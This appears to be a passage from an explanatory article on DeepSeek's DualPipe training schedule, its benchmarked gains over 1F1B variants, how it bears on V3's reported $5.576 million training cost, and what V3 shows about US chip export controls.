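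Moonshot still overlapped expert communication with computation. It used interleaved 1F1B, in which each GPU holds several smaller slices, called virtual stages, from different parts of the model. Extra micro-batches in the warm-up made the overlap possible, as in Megatron-Core. The smaller slices created more pipeline traffic, which Moonshot overlapped with weight-gradient computation.

Moonshot's objection to a second copy of the weights does not apply to DualPipeV. *BSIPipe* (Ni and Chen, 2026) still keeps two copies. It runs two V-shaped pipelines in opposite directions to train on long texts, and uses tensor parallelism to reduce the memory needed per GPU. In tests with 1.3-billion-parameter models on 32 GPUs, it was on average 11 to 13% faster than comparable methods that also split long texts into parts. A second copy can still be worthwhile where tensor parallelism is practical, but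 DeepSeek had ruled out tensor parallelism for V3's training.

### Tests of DualPipeV

Researchers at the University of Washington tested DualPipeV in a training system that lets users specify their own schedules. Frisella, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Piper*, trained two small mixture-of-experts models on A100 GPUs, with 4-way expert parallelism:

| Model and GPUs | Software running DualPipeV | Compared with | Gain in throughput |
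|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1B, 32 GPUs | Piper | Piper's 1F1B | 13% |
| Qwen3 1B, 32 GPUs | TorchTitan | TorchTitan's 1F1B | 3% |
| Qwen3 9B, 16 GPUs | Piper | Piper's interleaved 1F1B | 10% |
| Qwen3 9B, 16 GPUs | Piper | Megatron's interleaved 1F1B | 6% |

Overlap probably accounts for only part of the 13%, because DualPipeV also gives each GPU two slices of the model, and interleaving alone made Piper 5% faster than its plain 1F1B. But V3 used far larger expert-parallel groups that spanned eight nodes, so it had more communication to hide and probably more to gain from overlap.

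The comparison with Megatron is harder to interpret. Megatron had faster code for individual operations, but the researchers routed its traffic within each node over a slower connection to imitate a larger cluster. They describe Megatron as lacking this kind of overlap, although NVIDIA's March 2026 report describes one, so the 6% is probably the margin over Megatron without its own overlap method.

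TorchTitan, a PyTorch training framework, gained little from the same schedule. The University of Washington's *Introducing Piper* attributes this to how TorchTitan launches work on the GPU. Separate threads launch the forward and backward passes without coordinating, so operations that should overlap sometimes run one after the other. Piper uses a single thread to schedule both passes.

Other traffic can also slow the exchanges among experts. In one DualPipe setup, Frisella and colleagues found that these exchanges took 1.46 times as long when the GPUs were also combining gradients in the background.

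DeepSeek's published code determines which chunks run together but leaves much of the difficult work to users. DeepSeek tells them to write their own function for overlapping the operations inside each pair, because those operations depend on the model.

*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that NVIDIA's own overlap method, running on interleaved 1F1B, was faster than DualPipeV when each GPU held many virtual stages. The gap narrowed with longer pipelines and more micro-batches, where both methods came close to the best possible overlap. NVIDIA was testing its own software and does not state how large the differences were. Still, the result supports Qi and colleagues' argument, since NVIDIA's method keeps a single copy of the model.

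## How much of DeepSeek's low training cost DualPipe explains

DualPipe drew attention partly because DeepSeek reported spending so little on V3. It put the training cost at $5.576 million, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. On 27 January 2025, NVIDIA lost about half a trillion dollars in market value. Lyons (2025) argues in *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* that DeepSeek's cost table played a key role in the sell-off.

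### How DeepSeek arrived at $5.576 million

The table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* multiplies the GPU-hours of each training phase by an assumed rental price of $2:

| Phase | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
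| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

At $3 an hour, the same training would cost $8.4 million, so GPU-hours are more informative than the price. DeepSeek says the total excludes earlier research and ablation experiments (test runs that change or remove one design feature to measure its effect).

The GPU-hours match the training speed that Zhao and colleagues published in May 2025. At 272.8 billion tokens a day, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours on 2,048 GPUs. DeepSeek reported both the GPU-hours and the speed, so the match shows only that the company's figures are consistent with each other.

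The research group Epoch AI checked whether the total was plausible in *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, using the standard estimate that training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The GPUs would have had to run at about 23% of their peak 8-bit speed to finish in the reported time.

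That rate is unremarkable, and Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported its costs. If anything, the low utilization raised the question of why the run had cost so much. Epoch AI assumed a slower version of the H800 than DeepSeek used. At the speed Zhao and colleagues measured, 385 trillion operations per second per GPU, utilization is about 19% of the 8-bit peak, so the reported total is no less plausible.

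### One training run and the company behind it

The dispute over the "$6 million model" was therefore mostly about what the number should include. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis published the best-known critique, *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), on 31 January 2025. It estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 NVIDIA Hopper GPUs, a generation that includes the H800. DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded and financed it, and the two companies also used them for trading, research and serving models to customers.

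Patel and colleagues put spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They were also confident that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in GPUs.

SemiAnalysis states the size of DeepSeek's GPU fleet as a belief and refers readers to its Accelerator Model for details. Its breakdown lists about 10,000 H800s, about 10,000 H100s and orders for many more H20s, a later chip for the Chinese market, so the total may include chips that DeepSeek had ordered but not received. Outsiders cannot check this estimate as easily as the GPU-hours of a training run.

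SemiAnalysis appears to have raised its estimate of the server cost later, since Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek* quotes the firm as putting it at $1.3 billion. Neither estimate is the cost of training V3, because the servers last for years and are used for many other jobs.

Patel and colleagues call the $6 million figure wrong and compare it to quoting one item on a bill of materials as the price of the whole product. They point out that a team spent several months developing multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving technique used in V3. This is a fair criticism of the headlines, but DeepSeek had stated the main exclusions itself. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* includes a correction on this point, explaining that its statement "the cited numbers are not yet true" referred mostly to the public's reaction.

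In his *Written Testimony* to the US House science committee, Gregory Allen likewise said that DeepSeek's figure left out hundreds of earlier experiments. He also said it left out post-training, although DeepSeek's table includes a small amount for it.

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis considered DeepSeek the best lab releasing open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They credited it with innovations that leading labs had not yet achieved, and expected Western companies to copy them almost immediately. They were less impressed by its 8-bit training, which they said leading US labs had used for some time.

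In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, accepted the $6 million as the cost of one run but objected to comparing it with the billions that US companies spend overall. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. He also wrote that 50,000 Hopper chips would cost around $1 billion, so if DeepSeek had that many, its total spending was not vastly different from that of US laboratories.

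Amodei also argued that V3 was no cheaper than the industry's trend would predict. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as the leading US ones should have become three to four times cheaper. He judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind on the same scale, so by his reasoning an eightfold lower cost would be normal. Amodei had a commercial interest in this conclusion, and the estimate depends on his own view of V3's quality. But he did credit DeepSeek with real innovations, including pushing the mixture-of-experts method further than before, which DualPipe helped make possible.

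Lyons adds that American laboratories that need investors benefit from quoting high costs, while a self-funded Chinese company with few chips benefits from quoting low ones. He notes that nobody outside those laboratories knows what their figures include.

Even the hardware for this one run would have cost far more to buy than DeepSeek's estimate for renting it. Amodei's figure of $1 billion for 50,000 chips implies about $20,000 each, or $41 million for the run's 2,048. The network would be an additional expense, which Zhao and colleagues, in a comparison of designs, estimate at $9 million for 2,048 GPUs. That is more than the estimated rental cost of the whole training run.

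DeepSeek came closest to replying later in 2025, in a peer-reviewed article in *Nature*. According to heise online's *Deepseek-R1*, the company reported that training R1 on 512 H800s cost $294,000. Epoch AI had estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost about $1 million. DeepSeek's figure can only cover that additional work, since training V3 cost far more, and it again describes training rather than the company's total spending.

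### What overlap saved

DeepSeek did not publish the cost of a V3 run without overlap. The figures below are therefore original estimates, worked out from other measurements.

The first estimate uses NVIDIA's tests on H100s, in which communication among experts took 30 to 40% of each iteration without overlap and under 5% with it. If communication that wasn't overlapped with computation took 5% of V3's 2.664 million pre-training GPU-hours, everything else took 2.53 million. Without overlap, those 2.53 million hours would have been 60 to 70% of the total, so pre-training would have taken 3.6 to 4.2 million GPU-hours.

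A second estimate relies on DeepSeek's statement that communication took about as long as computation. The overlapped phase lasted 13.95 seconds of each 19.93-second step. Without the overlap, that phase would have taken about twice as long, which would have lengthened the step to about 34 seconds and raised pre-training to about 4.5 million GPU-hours.

A third estimate, based on the volume of data, comes from Epoch AI, which calculated that sending every token to eight experts over InfiniBand would take about 11 days for the forward dispatch alone. With the return trips and the backward pass, communication could easily have taken longer than the entire run. Epoch AI meant this as a pessimistic case and listed overlapping communication with computation as one of the ways DeepSeek addressed the problem.

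V3 reduces the communication load by sending each token over InfiniBand only once per node, to at most four nodes. It also uses one byte per number for dispatch, where Epoch AI assumed two, though combine still uses two. At a practical 40 GB/s per GPU, and if the backward pass sends as much data as the forward pass, the exchanges take about 21 days. Adding those 21 days to the 54-day run gives 3.7 million GPU-hours.

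| Assumption about pre-training | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| With overlap, as DeepSeek reported | 2.7 million | $5.3 million |
| No overlap, communication at 30 to 40% of the time | 3.6–4.2 million | $7.2–8.4 million |
| No overlap, 21 extra days of exchanges | 3.7 million | $7.4 million |
| No overlap, main phase twice as long | 4.5 million | $9.1 million |

On these assumptions, overlap saved between $1.9 million and $3.7 million, or roughly a quarter to two fifths of what pre-training would otherwise have cost. Without overlap, the run would have needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as many GPU-hours. Amodei writes that leading AI companies regularly find improvements of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and occasionally 10x. Overlap would fall between 1.2x and 2x.

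The table does not include the slowdown from reserving SMs for communication. Without overlap, the GPUs could use all their SMs for computation and then switch to communication. Accounting for this slowdown under the earlier assumptions lowers the range based on NVIDIA's tests to 3.2–3.7 million GPU-hours, or $6.4–7.5 million, and the saving to $1.1–2.2 million.

The estimate with a doubled main phase is too low in one respect, because it keeps the measured 2.06-second bubble, and a one-way schedule without overlap would have a larger one. With the illustrative times used earlier, DeepSeek's formulas give ZB1P a bubble about 2.4 times as large as DualPipe's on 16 ranks. That would add about three seconds to each step and $0.8 million to the cost, for a total of about $9.9 million.

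All these estimates assume that DeepSeek would have trained the same model in the same way without DualPipe, which it probably wouldn't have. If its engineers couldn't overlap communication with computation, they would have had good reason to use fewer nodes per expert-parallel group or a different model. The savings also come mainly from this overlap, which NVIDIA has since achieved with a one-way pipeline.

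### The other savings

Even if V3 had taken 4.5 million GPU-hours, it would have used far fewer than some other large models. The programmer Simon Willison compared it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train on about 15 trillion tokens. That is about 11 times the GPU-hours V3 actually used.

Most of this gap comes from sparse activation, which cuts V3's arithmetic per token to about a tenth of Llama's. The two runs therefore performed similar amounts of arithmetic per GPU-hour. Llama's figures imply about 330 trillion operations per second per GPU, compared with 385 trillion for V3. The comparison is loose because Meta and DeepSeek used different GPUs and number formats.

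Without overlap, V3's rate would have dropped to between 230 and 280 trillion. Overlap therefore preserved much of the benefit of sparse activation, so it is hard to assign each technique a separate share of the saving.

Less idle time helps explain DeepSeek's low training cost, but the comparison with Llama suggests that it is the smaller part of the explanation. DeepSeek's GPUs did somewhat more computation per hour than Meta's, and V3 needed far less computation per token. Lyons instead attributes the savings in GPU-hours, and so the low cost, to less idle time.

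Arithmetic in FP8, an 8-bit number format, also reduced the cost. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that FP8 in theory doubles the speed of matrix multiplication compared with 16-bit numbers. The gain for a complete training run is smaller, because attention and several other operations stay at higher precision and converting numbers takes time. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that FP8 improved overall performance by about 10 to 25% for large mixture-of-experts models on various hardware.

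If V3 gained as much, pre-training without FP8 would have cost $5.9 to $6.7 million. The saving of $0.5 to $1.3 million overlaps with the lower estimates for hiding communication, so it is unclear from these figures which technique saved more. FP8 also reduced communication by halving the data sent during dispatch.

DeepSeek also avoided the cost of repeating parts of V3's training. It reported no irrecoverable jumps in the loss and no returns to an earlier checkpoint.

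### What V3 shows about export controls

DeepSeek could not freely buy NVIDIA's best chips, so commentators soon treated V3 as a test of US export controls. Those who argue that the controls failed say that NVIDIA designed the H800 around them and DeepSeek then wrote software to hide most of the communication between GPUs. Lyons sees DeepSeek's low-level programming as a direct response to the H800's halved interconnect bandwidth.

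DeepSeek would probably have wanted something like DualPipe even on unrestricted chips, because the main bottleneck was InfiniBand, which US export rules had not slowed. DualPipe is therefore limited evidence that the restrictions drove DeepSeek's efficiency work. The chips' slower NVLink mattered more in the decision not to use tensor parallelism.

The controls also seem to have limited how many GPUs DeepSeek could use together. Zhao and colleagues write that V3's network design could theoretically connect up to 16,384 GPUs, but that DeepSeek deployed just over two thousand "due to policy and regulatory constraints". Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that the company has far more GPUs, but they describe them as spread over several locations and shared among many uses, so the two accounts are compatible.

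Software could make up for only part of such a shortage. By the estimates in the table, overlap let 2,048 GPUs do work that would have taken roughly 2,800 to 3,500 without it. That is a large gain for one scheduling method, but far short of the 16,384 GPUs that the network could have connected. Companies with more chips can use the method too, since DeepSeek published it and NVIDIA offers its own version.

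Amodei, who supports stricter export controls, argued that they were meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining the millions of chips he expected the most advanced AI to require, not to keep a few tens of thousands out of China. He also doubted that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations, because he thought the company had not been much shorter of resources than its US competitors. This is in some tension with Zhao and colleagues' account of the two-thousand-GPU limit, although a company can own many GPUs and still be unable to connect them for one run.

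Whether DeepSeek broke export rules is a separate question. V3's reported training used only H800s, which the United States allowed to be exported until October 2023. Amodei thought DeepSeek's H800s had probably arrived before the ban. H20 exports were still allowed when he wrote, but H100s had been banned since their release, so he reasoned that any DeepSeek had must have been smuggled. NVIDIA said that DeepSeek's advances fully complied with export controls.

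There is stronger evidence of circumvention for later models. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026) examines published model weights for traces of their initial values, which depend on the hardware that generated them. DeepSeek-V4's weights match NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which the United States bars companies from exporting to China. DeepSeek's earlier models match Hopper, which is consistent with its account of V3.

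The traces show which hardware created the initial weights and make it likely, but not certain, that Blackwell chips also did the training. That training could have been legal. Сизов (2026), in *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї*, a Ukrainian news report, notes that the chips may have been in data centres outside China, which Chinese companies often use. The report also cites Epoch AI's estimate that about two million advanced chips reached China in 2024 and 2025 through arrangements that concealed their destination. If that estimate is right, enforcement now matters far more to the controls than any saving from DualPipe.
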